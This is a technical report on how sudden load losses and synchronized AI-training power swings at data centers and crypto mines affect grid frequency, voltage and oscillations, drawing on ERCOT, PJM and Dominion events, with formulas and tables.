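ERCOT has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which large users dropped at least 100 MW after a fault. Cryptocurrency mines account for 28 of them, and none has involved a traditional data center. Three others occurred at single industrial sites whose motors run through electronic drives. The largest industrial loss was 818 MW, more than the data center losses in Ohio and Ireland, so sensitivity to voltage dips is not unique to computing.

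The mines often lost load during voltage dips that a planner might consider harmless. ERCOT (2024) reports reductions of 17% to 66% of demand in the southern part of its grid, where faults on all three phases caused larger losses than faults on one. A dip to 0.844 pu on a single phase removed 19% of the load, but under the planners' rule of thumb of 0.7 or 0.75 pu it would have caused no loss. A fault in West Texas on December 29, 2023 took the voltage at two mines to zero, and they lost their entire demand of 145.8 MW.

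Mines also vary in how fast they recover. After a fault on June 24, 2025, one mine that had dropped tens of megawatts recovered in five minutes, while another took two hours. Oil and gas sites also lost load in that event.

In January 2026, NERC published a review of load losses at cryptocurrency mines. The mines cut their demand when grid operators had expected them to stay fully connected, according to *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*, a summary by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas under NERC. The review makes seven suggestions for further analysis, equipment changes and operations. It covers protection schemes, cooling systems and the mines' return to the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Posted*.

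PJM's slides on the lessons from NERC's reviews (PJM, 2026) note that these improvements are unlikely to solve the problem for faults on more than one phase. These faults cause the largest load reductions in ERCOT's data. One-phase faults are much more common on overhead lines, so the improvements could still prevent many losses, though not the worst ones.

The number of events in Texas has risen since 2023 with no sign of improvement, according to Savalia's summary of NERC's 2026 State of Reliability report. A growing number of large sites would produce more events even if each site behaved as before, so the rise does not show that individual mines have become more sensitive.

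### Are the losses getting larger?

The largest data center loss was about 1,500 MW in 2024, between 1,500 and 1,800 MW in 2025, and about 3,800 MW in 2026. Five events in Virginia are too few to establish a steady trend, and two of the three in 2025 were smaller than the one in 2024. The amount of load lost depends on where the fault occurs, how many phases it affects and how often the line recloses.

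The largest loss grew by about 150% between 2024 and 2026, while the summer peak in Dominion's zone rose by only about 9%, from 23,127 to 25,192 MW. Data center load has probably grown faster than the zone's total, but hardly by 150% in two years. The second wave of transfers and the location of the fault must also have contributed to the larger loss.

Clustering makes large losses possible. Every recorded data center loss above 1,000 MW happened in Northern Virginia, each after a fault on a single 230 kV line. Dominion notes that these lines were not all inside Loudoun County's main data center district. The losses up to February 2026 each affected between 18 and 40 substations. A fault can therefore disconnect many data centers without occurring next to them.

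### Gaps in the record

The list of 44 events is almost certainly incomplete. NERC's State of Reliability report counts two data center losses above 1,000 MW in 2025, which match the February and June events in Virginia. It also counts "many more" above 100 MW. Cheerla and Yogarathnam's catalog has only three others above 100 MW in the United States that year, one in Virginia and two in Ohio. Unless NERC's count includes cryptocurrency mines, utilities have recorded losses that they have not described publicly.

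The published figures have also increased over time. An overview that ERCOT engineer Eric Meier prepared in May 2025 lists two faults in AEP's territory, at sites of 68 and 80 MW, and gives 321 MW as the largest Irish loss. It appears in a presentation from CIGRE USNC (2025), the US branch of an international association of grid engineers. The later catalog lists three Ohio events, with losses of up to 428 MW, and an Irish maximum of 387 MW. Later events and better data may each explain some of the increase. The overview also mentions a load reduction of about 1,500 MW in Texas, but gives no date or breakdown by type of customer.

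Records of data centers riding through faults are harder to find than records of load losses, because a site that stays connected causes no disturbance and there is little reason to investigate it. The catalog includes only one such case, the 200 MW data center in the western United States. Without a count of faults that caused no load loss, nobody can calculate how likely a fault is to disconnect a given data center.

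Even after a well-documented event, utilities may not know which data centers disconnected. Dominion's transmission meters record the total power a substation delivers but don't show how much each data center draws. Customers can also switch between a normal and an alternate feeder, so investigators sometimes struggled to establish which substation was serving a site when the fault occurred. ESIG recommends high-resolution meters at each facility for this reason.

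There is very little public information about AI's part in these losses. Cheerla and Yogarathnam's catalog separates data centers from mines, but not AI training from cloud computing. Dominion says the two Northern Virginia clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, which suggests that much of the lost load served websites and cloud customers, though the same buildings could also have been running AI training or inference.

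To find out whether a training site took part in a load loss, investigators would need the owner's records of what its servers and backup equipment were doing at the time. Better meters would not be enough. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a pause in computing and a transfer to backup power can look the same at the point of interconnection.

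## What a sudden load loss does to frequency and voltage

A load loss raises both frequency and voltage, and the size of the grid determines which matters more. On the small Texas grid, frequency limits how much load the grid can safely lose at once. In Virginia, operators have had more trouble with voltage.

### How fast the frequency rises

When data centers leave the grid, the frequency starts to rise at the rate

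RoCoF = f₀ × ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost load in gigawatts, and E the rotors' kinetic energy in gigawatt-seconds (GW-s). The table applies this to a loss of 3.8 GW, the size of the July 2026 event in Virginia. The last column gives the time in which the frequency would rise by 0.4 Hz if nothing slowed it down.

| Grid | Stored energy | Initial RoCoF | Time to rise 0.4 Hz |
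|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Interconnection | 1,500 GW-s (assumed) | 0.08 Hz/s | 5.3 s |
| Texas | 201 GW-s | 0.57 Hz/s | 0.7 s |
| Texas, lower inertia | 174 GW-s | 0.66 Hz/s | 0.6 s |

The Texas energy figures come from Kang's *Status Update* (2026), an ERCOT simulation study of a future grid. Its lower-inertia case treats about 22 synchronous generators as having no inertia. The Eastern figure is only an illustration.

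The same equation can be used to estimate the Irish grid's stored energy from how fast its frequency changed. The fastest change in the four Irish events was 0.26 Hz per second. If the largest loss, 387 MW, caused it, the grid had about 37 GW-s of stored energy at the time, less than a fifth of the Texas figure. In that case, a loss one-tenth the size of Virginia's moved the frequency about three times as fast as the table gives for the Eastern Interconnection.

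Governors then cut the turbines' output. With the common setting, in which 3 Hz spans a generator's whole output range, the frequency settles above normal by roughly

Δf = 3 Hz × ΔP / C,

where C is the combined rating of the generators that can respond. Holding a surplus of 3.2 GW to a rise of 0.4 Hz takes 24 GW of such generators, each with room to reduce its output by 13% of its rating. With only 12 GW, the rise would be 0.8 Hz. The formula leaves out the small deviations that governors ignore, and the slight extra power that motors draw when they turn faster.

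### What instruments recorded

The table compares measured peaks from two events in Virginia and one in Texas. The last column assumes the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before each event.

| Event | Load lost | Peak frequency | Rise per GW lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | 0.031 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | 0.024 Hz |
| West Texas, December 2022 | About 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | 0.151 Hz |

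The assumed starting frequency matters for the Virginia events because grid frequency normally varies by a few hundredths of a hertz. If it had been 60.011 Hz before the 2024 event, the frequency rise per gigawatt lost would be the same for both events. The timing of the losses could also explain the difference. The 2026 loss came in two drops more than a minute apart. If the frequency peaked after the first drop, of 2,970 MW, the rise was 0.031 Hz per gigawatt, which matches the 2024 figure.

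Such explanations cannot account for the contrast with Texas, where a loss of nearly the same size raised the frequency five times as far as in Virginia in 2024. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reports that the Texas frequency took 12 minutes and 27 seconds to recover, compared with about four minutes in Virginia. The high frequency or the disturbed voltage also tripped 112 MW of thermal generation during the Texas event.

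Data centers played little part in that event. A circuit breaker failed, so a three-phase fault lasted 19 cycles, about a third of a second, and hundreds of customers of all kinds cut their demand. Ten large electronic loads accounted for about 162 MW of the reduction, and 24 oil and gas sites for about 420 MW. Other accounts put the total between 1,398 and nearly 1,700 MW. Reuters reporter Tim McLaughlin gives the higher figure, which he equates to about 5% of the grid's demand. That is not much more than the 3.8% that PJM lost in July 2026, but PJM is only one part of its interconnection, so its loss was a smaller share of the interconnection's total demand.

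### Restoring the balance

To bring the frequency back to normal, each operator in a large interconnection must first work out whether the surplus arose in its own area. Area control error (ACE) answers this:

ACE = (T − T_s) + β(f − f_s).

Here T is the area's net exports, T_s its scheduled exports, f the actual frequency and f_s the scheduled one. The frequency bias β is the number of megawatts by which the area should adjust for each hertz of deviation. (NERC's version of the formula gives β a negative sign and subtracts the term.)

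After a load loss in Virginia, governors in neighboring areas also cut output, so those areas import power they had not scheduled. For these areas, the first term is negative and the second is positive. The two roughly cancel, so the areas' control systems take no further action. In PJM both terms are positive, and their sum approximates the lost load.

The July 2026 readings fit this well. PJM's net exports rose by 3,185 MW and its ACE by 4,174 MW. If scheduled exports stayed the same and both readings came at the frequency peak, the 989 MW difference was the frequency term, which implies a β of about 10,750 MW per hertz. The rise in exports equals 84% of the fall in PJM's demand, so neighboring areas absorbed most of the surplus at first. Texas has only small links to other grids, so it has to absorb nearly all of a surplus itself.

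Generators already at their minimum output cannot reduce it further when load is lost, and on a night of light demand they may be a large share of the generators running. They still contribute inertia, but they don't count toward C in the settling formula, and the operator can lower their output only by shutting them off. A generator that shuts off may need hours to restart, and the data centers will need power again by then.

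### How high voltage spreads the loss

The reactive power that a line absorbs varies with the square of its current, so a line that loses half its current when data centers leave absorbs only a quarter as much, and the voltage rises. The output of capacitors varies with the square of the voltage. At 1.07 pu a capacitor bank supplies 14% more reactive power than at normal voltage, which adds to the rise. A rough estimate of the size of the rise is

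ΔV ≈ ΔQ / S_sc,

where ΔV is in per unit, ΔQ is the surplus of reactive power, and S_sc is the short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point. A surplus of 600 MVAR would raise the voltage by 0.05 pu where the short-circuit capacity is 12,000 megavolt-amperes, and by 0.15 pu where it is 4,000.

In July 2024, the voltage in Northern Virginia reached 1.07 pu. NERC did not consider this a reliability risk, though operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to bring the voltage back to normal. The margin for data centers was small, because the ITIC curve limits sustained voltage for computing equipment to 1.1 pu.

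Two years later, in July 2026, high voltage probably did disconnect more load. If PJM is right that the first drop in load caused the second, the overvoltage made the loss 37% larger.

In an invented example of such a chain, a cluster of data centers operates at 1.02 pu, and every 1,000 MW lost raises the voltage by 0.02 pu. A fault causes a voltage dip that removes 3,000 MW, and the voltage then climbs to 1.08 pu. Sites drawing another 800 MW tolerated the dip but transfer to backup power above 1.07 pu, and their transfer raises the voltage to 1.096 pu. Sites drawing a further 500 MW have a threshold of 1.09 pu, so they trip too, and the voltage reaches 1.106 pu. If the remaining sites tolerate 1.12 pu, the chain ends there, with 4,300 MW lost. A study that tests each site only against the original dip would predict a loss of 3,000 MW. For this reason, Cheerla and Yogarathnam conclude that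 a cluster's behavior is not the sum of independently modeled sites, and that a model without an overvoltage response cannot reproduce the chain.

Operators can stop the chain by disconnecting capacitors, but this takes time. In July 2026, the first capacitor bank disconnected 67 seconds after the first drop, in the same second as the next drop.

E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages* describes a faster chain, in which the rising frequency trips nearby data centers within tenths of a second, before generators or operators can react. The Virginia events do not fit that pattern, because the two load drops were far apart and the frequency never exceeded 60.092 Hz. Such a chain is more plausible on a small grid.

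High voltage or frequency can also trip generators. Losing some generation during a surplus initially helps bring the frequency back toward normal. But protective relays act without coordinating the total they disconnect, so together they could remove too much generation and turn the surplus into a shortage. The grid could also lose machines that had been absorbing reactive power.

### When the load comes back

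A load loss creates a second hazard when the load returns. Operators cut generation within minutes to match the lower demand, so load that returns all at once has the same effect as the failure of several large power stations. The RoCoF equation applies again, but the frequency now falls.

Voltage can also sag when the load returns, because operators may by then have removed capacitors and connected reactors, as they did in July 2026. The returning load then draws heavy current through a network set up for light load. A deep enough sag could make some sites switch back to their batteries.

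The danger of load returning depends on its timing. Load that comes back within a second or two cancels the surplus before generators have adjusted much. Kang simulated return delays of one and two seconds and found that the Texas grid performed better when large electronic loads reconnected within two seconds of the voltage's recovery. A return spread over half an hour is also manageable, because the operator can raise generation over several rounds of dispatch. A large block that returns together after a few minutes is harder to manage. Backup generators could make this more likely, since sites that start them at the same moment and have similar minimum running times become ready to return at about the same time.

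So far, the lost load has returned smoothly. In June 2025, about 1,300 MW came back between 20 and 90 seconds after the loss, or about 1,100 MW per minute if the return was even. In July 2026, 3,800 MW took up to half an hour to return, an average of about 130 MW per minute. NERC reported no significant problems when load returned after the 2024 event, but it advises grid operators to write ramp rates into their agreements with large customers.

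### How much load Texas can afford to lose

ERCOT has spent two years working out a limit on simultaneous load loss. In November 2024, its *Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2024) proposed that no single failure should cause the loss of more than 1,000 MW of load. By September 2025, its planners were using 2,600 MW, according to *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025). In June 2026, ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) raised the proposed limit to 3,200 MW, citing studies that found unacceptable risks to frequency stability above that level.

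ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes the first of these analyses, presented in May 2025. Engineers searched past operating data for the moment when generators had the least room to reduce output at a moderate level of inertia, and chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. They did not choose the moment of lowest inertia, because inertia is usually lowest when wind and solar output is high, and wind and solar farms can reduce their output. The engineers assumed that the lost load stayed off. Batteries in service that night supplied 582 MW of the room to reduce output, and the engineers left out everything built since, including newer batteries.

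ERCOT wants the frequency to stay below 60.4 Hz after a load loss, and the size of the loss that would push it that high depends strongly on inertia, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025). A single megawatt limit on load loss will therefore be too strict at many hours, and could be too lenient if conditions become worse than those in the study.

The 3,200 MW limit covers both the load that a fault cuts off directly and the load that customers' own equipment disconnects. Huang (2026), in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, distinguishes it from a rule ERCOT approved in May 2025. That rule bars newer projects from connecting in a way that lets one of the specified failures directly cut off more than 1,000 MW. In a second set of *PGRR Comments* (2026), filed in August, ERCOT proposes that planners test the 3,200 MW limit under off-peak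 conditions and review it at least every two years.

The August text also excludes "momentary" reductions without defining the word, but a very large loss can matter even if it is brief. By the RoCoF equation, losing 5 GW for one second could raise the frequency by as much as 0.75 Hz on a grid with 201 GW-s of stored energy. Any response from governors and batteries within that second would reduce the rise.

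If a possible loss exceeds the limit, planners first look for transmission upgrades that cost less than $200 million. ERCOT may then restrict how much new large load can connect, or curtail large users in real time. It will probably have to rely mainly on these last two measures, because in its simulations upgrades made a negligible difference for some faults "even with absurd amounts of added devices". ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) also describes tests of a new reserve of 300 to 1,500 MW that would start to counteract high frequency at 60.15 Hz and respond fully within a quarter of a second. The reserve raised the tolerable loss too little to justify the effort.

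ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee recommended a later revision of the proposal on November 18, 2026, and sent it to the Board, which has not yet decided.

Simulations suggest that Texas could reach the limit soon. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) modeled about 20 GW of large loads at their full approved capacity and simulated normally cleared three-phase faults at 147 places on the grid. Four groups of sites, two in West Texas and two in the north, could each lose 5,438 to 5,957 MW, or 89% to 96% of the group's approved capacity.

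None of these groups currently draws as much as 3,200 MW. The individual peaks of all the large users in ERCOT's June 2026 figures summed to 3,966 MW, so a 3,200 MW loss would have removed about 80% of that total in one event. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) warns that the grid operator may impose operating constraints on any group that exceeds the threshold or is about to.

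### Why no blackout has followed

The Eastern Interconnection is so large that the Virginia losses barely moved its frequency. At the measured rise of 0.024 to 0.031 Hz per gigawatt, losing all 10 GW of computational load that PJM serves at large sites would raise the frequency by about 0.24 to 0.31 Hz. This extrapolation is crude, and the rise would be larger on a night with low demand. Still, it suggests that frequency alone is unlikely to black out the East in the next few years; local voltage is the more immediate danger there.

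Conditions were also favorable. Both July losses in Virginia occurred during substantial summer demand, when many generators are normally running well above their minimum. The faults cleared as designed, and operators had capacitors to disconnect and reactors to connect. Mughees and colleagues credit transmission protection and operator actions with preventing a cascading outage. Operators did help control the voltage, but they could not have acted within the first few seconds, so inertia and governors must have contained the initial rise in frequency.

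ERCOT said in its 2025 FAQ that Texas had not had larger load losses because no recent three-phase fault had struck the 345 kV network near a large number of electronic loads. Its studies at the time found that such a fault in West Texas could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW of load if all the sites there were running at their approved capacity.

The margin would be much thinner on a mild spring night. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) notes that fewer synchronous generators run when demand is low, which reduces inertia. Those that do run are closer to their minimum output, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up even before any load is lost. Data centers use nearly as much power at night as during the day, so losing them would remove a larger share of demand. The 3,800 MW lost in July 2026 was 22% of demand in Dominion's zone that morning, but it would have been 38% if the zone's demand had been 10,000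 MW.

Larger sites would narrow the margin at any hour. Some could use more than 4,000 MW, according to E&E News, so a single customer switching to backup power could remove more load than ERCOT thinks its grid can safely lose.

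## Why AI training makes power demand swing

AI training can disturb a grid even when no fault has occurred, because a site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts every few seconds for as long as the job runs.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, every accelerator processes its own part of a small batch of data. It computes the model's predictions in the forward pass, then computes gradients in the backward pass, which show how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error. Because the data differs between accelerators, so do the gradients. The accelerators average their gradients over the network in an exchange called all-reduce, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No accelerator can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

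*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how this affects power demand. During the two passes, an accelerator draws close to its thermal design power, the most it should draw for a sustained period. During the exchange, its arithmetic units do little work, and its draw can fall close to the idle level. Since all the accelerators in a job have to wait for the slowest one, their power draw falls and recovers together. Asynchronous training would avoid this, but it can make the model less accurate or slower to converge.

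Other events in a training job change its power draw faster or more slowly than each training step does. The table combines figures from Choukse and colleagues with figures from two later papers, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) and *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026).

| Event | How often | Effect on the job's power |
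|---|---|---|
| Bursts and short pauses within the computing phase | 5 to 30 times a second | A fast ripple |
| Exchange at the end of a step | From once a second or faster to once in tens of seconds | A drop toward idle, then a return |
| Checkpoint, restart or stalled exchange | Every few minutes, often irregularly | A drop that lasts until work resumes |
| Start, crash or end of the job | Rarely | All of the job's computing power appears or disappears |

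When a training job crashes, the effect resembles a sudden load loss, though so far a much smaller one than the load losses in Virginia. An operator can plan for the start of a job but not for a crash. Jensen and colleagues note that even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW a minute, so it would need three to six minutes to make up for a 60 MW change.

### Dominion's 0.40 Hz record

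The best public measurement of a training cycle comes from Dominion's grid, where engineers at first mistook it for an instability. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes how a line outage in July 2025 left a group of substations in Virginia dependent on one remaining line. The power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW and intermittently set off an alarm at 90% of the line's thermal limit. Operators reasonably linked the swings to the outage, because a weakened grid had already caused converter controls in the area to oscillate.

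The engineers used phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. The swings repeated at 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, with weaker components at multiples of that frequency. The engineers traced the swings to one of the two supply points of a 100 MW data center.

A recording of the whole day showed that the outage had not started the swings, because the data center's demand had been swinging at 0.40 Hz earlier in the day and did not change when the line went out. The swings had paused shortly before the outage for reasons inside the data center, so a short recording made it look as though the outage had set them off. The outage forced nearly all of the varying demand onto one line. The nearest power station, a 700 MW plant with four gas turbines, showed no noticeable response because the swing had spread over several lines and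 transformers before reaching it.

The engineers then reviewed about a year of data, starting when the supply point went into service in June 2024. Demand cycled at 0.7 Hz only until early September 2024. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

The first paper does not specify what the computers were doing, but *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) identifies the load as AI training. It explains that operators of such clusters routinely change how they schedule and divide the work. A planner therefore could not predict from a week of measurements at this site at what frequency its power demand would swing a month later. The paper also reports five bursts of faster variation, at up to 7 Hz, on top of the slow cycle in three hours of data from July 2025.

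### Other measurements

Meta reported in its 2024 paper on training Llama 3 that tens of thousands of accelerators could change their power draw at the same time, for instance while waiting for a checkpoint, and move a data center's demand by tens of megawatts. Jensen and colleagues illustrate such a job with 50,000 accelerators that draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a swing of 28 MW. Under the same assumptions, the 16,000 accelerators that trained the largest version of Llama 3 would produce a swing of about 9 MW.

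Choukse and colleagues have since published power readings from racks of Nvidia H100 accelerators during a large production job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a trace based on the same readings, and they point out that the deepest dips in the trace came about 22 seconds apart, or at 0.045 Hz. One job can thus vary strongly at several frequencies. Because the readings were taken at the racks, they do not show how much of the variation reached the grid.

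Measurements of whole facilities are very scarce. Cheerla and Yogarathnam's catalog lists 19 pieces of field evidence, and only the Dominion record shows a computing cycle at the grid connection. An attendee at a March 2026 webinar remarked that very few public load profiles come from actual facilities instead of test rigs, according to questions and answers published by NASPI (2026), a US group concerned with synchronized grid measurements. Researchers therefore reuse the few that exist. Both the test trace for EasyRider and the frequency range for the square-wave model below come from the H100 racks, so these two papers are not independent evidence of how training jobs in general behave.

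### The square-wave model

In the simplest model of a training job, power jumps between two levels, one for computing and one for communicating. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculate the swing between them as

ΔP = N × Δp, where Δp = (P_max − P_idle) / η.

N is the number of accelerators, P_max and P_idle are the power each draws at full load and when idle, and η is the share of power drawn from the grid that reaches the accelerators. Dividing by η makes the swing larger because power losses along the way rise and fall with the accelerators' demand.

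An H100 GPU draws up to 700 W, and about 100 W when idle. If 90% of the power reaches the chip, the power demand for each GPU can change by (700 − 100) / 0.9 = 667 W. A training job with 100,000 H100s would draw 11.1 MW when they are all idle and 77.8 MW when they are all at full power, a swing of 66.7 MW.

How strongly a grid reacts depends on the frequency of a disturbance, so engineers split the square wave into sine waves. The largest is usually the fundamental, which has the same period T as the training step. If the accelerators compute for a share d of each step, and time runs from the middle of the computing phase, its amplitude is

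ΔP₁ = (2/T) ∫ ΔP cos(2πt/T) dt = (2ΔP/π) × sin(πd),

with the integral taken from −dT/2 to dT/2. For d = 0.8, this gives 42.4 × 0.588, or about 25 MW. The amplitude is the distance from the average to the peak, so this component alone moves demand by 50 MW from top to bottom. (Krajacic and colleagues use the same formula with 4 in place of 2, because they define the swing as half the distance between the two levels.)

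The fundamental is largest when computing and communicating take equal time. With the same two power levels, it would be 42 MW at d = 0.5 but less than 7 MW at d = 0.95. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, conventional dense models spend well over half of each step computing. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, can spend more than half of each step communicating.

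A square wave also has components at multiples of its frequency, with amplitudes of (2ΔP/nπ) × |sin(nπd)| for the nth multiple. The component at twice the frequency is 20 MW when d = 0.8, almost as large as the fundamental, and zero when d = 0.5. The Dominion data center's demand had a clear component at 0.8 Hz, twice its main frequency. If that demand was roughly a square wave, the data center must have spent unequal amounts of time at high and low power.

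The model is best read as an upper limit because accelerators draw more than idle power while communicating, steps vary in length, and real transitions are less abrupt. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations* (2025) accounts for some of this by randomly varying each cycle's length and power levels, which spreads the swing over a band of frequencies instead of concentrating it at one.

Dominion's measurement suggests that the difference can be large. The swing is 86% of peak computing load in the H100 example, while the swing at the Virginia site was 10 to 15 MW, or 10 to 15% of the site's 100 MW rating. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the site may have been drawing less than its rating and the job may have used only part of the site. Even so, planners who assumed the full square wave for this site would have overestimated its swing several times over.

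### What newer accelerators change

Newer accelerators use more power per chip. Nvidia's GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Meta data center. If its idle draw were one-seventh of its maximum, as in the H100, demand from 100,000 of these chips would swing by 114 MW, with a fundamental of 43 MW at d = 0.8.

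A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so an owner who switches to 1,200 W chips has to install fewer. The swing therefore stays about the same share of the site's demand, unless the new chips idle at a different level or spend a different share of each training step communicating. The total size of a training job in megawatts matters more than the power of each chip, and jobs are growing. Some newer accelerators have built-in features that limit how fast their power changes.

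### What weakens the swing on its way to the grid

Server power supplies weaken fast ripple in power demand but hardly affect swings that last seconds. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the grid voltage. Changes in the facility's power therefore take at least about 50 milliseconds.

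These swings reach the grid because server power supplies store little energy. The capacitor in the earlier example of a 3 kW server supply can release about 60 joules before the server crashes. To keep a 2 kW drop lasting half a second from reaching the grid, it would have to absorb 1,000 joules. A conventional UPS stores far more energy in its batteries, but it doesn't use them while the grid voltage is normal, so changes in demand still pass through to the grid. Jensen and colleagues confirm that these systems are not built to smooth swings that last seconds.

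Software can shorten the pauses by overlapping computing with communication. An accelerator can start sending the gradients of one part of the model while it still computes those of another. Choukse and colleagues say that most jobs still have a significant pause at the end of each step, when no computing is left to overlap with the communication.

Swings also partly cancel if a site runs several unrelated jobs. The typical combined swing of M independent jobs of equal size grows with the square root of M, so ten jobs that each swing by 10 MW swing by about 32 MW together instead of 100 MW. This is an average, and the combined swing is larger when jobs align. Two jobs with steps of 2.50 and 2.55 seconds, for example, align about every two minutes, and their swings then add up in full.

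*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) considers whether jobs on one campus could also synchronize and stay synchronized. In its model, the jobs share a power cap, and controls slow them down after a short delay whenever their total demand exceeds it. Because the slowdown depends on the jobs' combined demand, each job affects the timing of the others. This mechanism is plausible, particularly on a campus with many near-identical jobs, but the evidence for it still comes only from modeling.

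### What makes the swing larger

The largest swings occur when a single job fills a site. Choukse and colleagues write that the servers for one large job can make up most of a data center, or several data centers on the same grid. With no other work to offset the job's pauses, the swing grows in proportion to the number of accelerators.

A training job that spans several sites can make their power demand swing together, even though they connect to different substations. Distance delays one site's swings relative to another's only slightly, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, while a training step may last seconds. If two equal sites were half a cycle apart for some other reason, their fundamental components would cancel at any point on the grid that responds equally to both, but their components at twice that frequency would add. With d =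 0.8 and 100,000 H100s at each site, the combined component at twice the fundamental frequency would be 40 MW.

### Why inference has no common rhythm

Inference uses the same accelerators, but it does not normally make thousands of them pause together. An inference server works on many requests at once and produces a little of each answer in every round. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the server adds new requests and removes finished ones at every round, so the rounds keep changing in size and the power variation spreads over a wide band of frequencies. New requests arrive at irregular times, and they add short bursts of power demand because reading a prompt takes more power than writing the answer.

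A large service also runs many separate copies of a model. If a hundred copies each vary by 1 MW independently, their total typically varies by about 10 MW. Krajacic and colleagues likewise expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step. Neither paper bases this on measurements of an inference site. Kimpson and colleagues inferred the pattern from how the software schedules requests, and they chose the size of the variations themselves.

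Planners can't assume a site will always do the same kind of work. Ardestani and colleagues note that their cluster can run either training or inference, and they plan its power supply for the early, largest-scale stage of training because that stage is the most demanding.

### Finding synchronized load in grid measurements

Operators who don't know what a data center is running can look for the training cycle in their own measurements. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a way to do this with the readings that control rooms already collect. An ordinary alarm watches one substation at a time. Their method measures how far the fast changes in demand at several substations move together over the last 30 seconds. If N substations vary equally and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the index is

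SI = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For three substations, the index is 0.33 if they vary independently, 0.87 at a correlation of 0.8, and 1 if they move in perfect step. An alarm sounds when the index stays above a threshold for a set time, and the same calculation shows which substations are moving together.

The method worked well on a simulated grid with three AI data centers, but it may not do as well on a real one. The paper assumes that power spikes during communication and that each episode lasts 10 to 30 seconds, whereas the H100 readings show power falling during communication, often for much less time. The index would still detect shared dips as readily as shared spikes. A bigger limitation is that the method takes only one reading per second, which is too slow to correctly capture anything faster than 0.5 Hz. The 0.7 Hz cycle that Dominion recorded in 2024 would appear as 0.3 Hz. The method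 would also miss a job that affects only one substation, because it works by comparing substations.

Dominion's engineers have developed a method for detecting when demand swings start and stop at a single site. It divides a recording with 30 readings a second into one-minute windows, calculates how much the demand varies at each frequency, and marks the moments when the pattern changes. On the three hours of data from July 2025, it correctly marked the start and end of all five fast bursts and raised no false alarms in the quiet periods between them. Because it needs the complete recording, it can currently help engineers understand a site but can't warn operators as a swing begins.

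Measuring the fastest variations requires instruments that take more readings per second. Thirty readings a second can show oscillations only up to 15 Hz, but some fluctuations within the computing phase reach 59 Hz, according to NASPI's answers. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, NERC considers even 60 readings a second too few for the upper part of that range and says that 120 or 240 would give more accurate results.

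## How power swings can excite grids, generator shafts and power electronics

The 10 to 15 MW swing that Dominion recorded is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of megawatts the grid serves, and at most frequencies the grid hardly responds to it. A swing becomes dangerous when it repeats at the natural frequency of part of the power system, because each cycle then adds to the motion left from the previous one.

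Data centers can take part in three kinds of oscillation, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Mechanism | Frequency | What keeps it going | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-area oscillation | 0.1–1 Hz | A training cycle pushes regions of the grid back and forth | Simulated for data centers, measured on the grid for a faulty power plant |
| Shaft twisting | About 5–55 Hz | Fast ripple in demand pushes on a turbine-generator shaft | Simulated |
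| Converter instability | 11–23 Hz in the known cases | The load's own power electronics | Measured on the grid and inside a facility |

### Resonance

Engineers call a natural oscillation a mode. After a single disturbance, the mode swings at its own frequency f_m and dies away. The damping ratio ζ describes how quickly this happens; at 5% damping, each swing is about 27% smaller than the last.

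If a load keeps pushing at a frequency f, the mode settles into a steady oscillation. Compared with the response to an equally large but very slow push, the size of this oscillation is

A = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²), where r = f / f_m.

When the two frequencies match, r equals 1 and the formula reduces to

A = 1 / (2ζ).

A mode with 5% damping therefore amplifies the push tenfold. With 3% damping the factor is about 17, and with 10% it is 5. The amplification falls off quickly on either side of the mode's frequency. With 5% damping, the factor is 4.8 when the load's frequency is 10% below the mode's, 1.3 at half the mode's frequency, and 0.33 at twice the mode's frequency.

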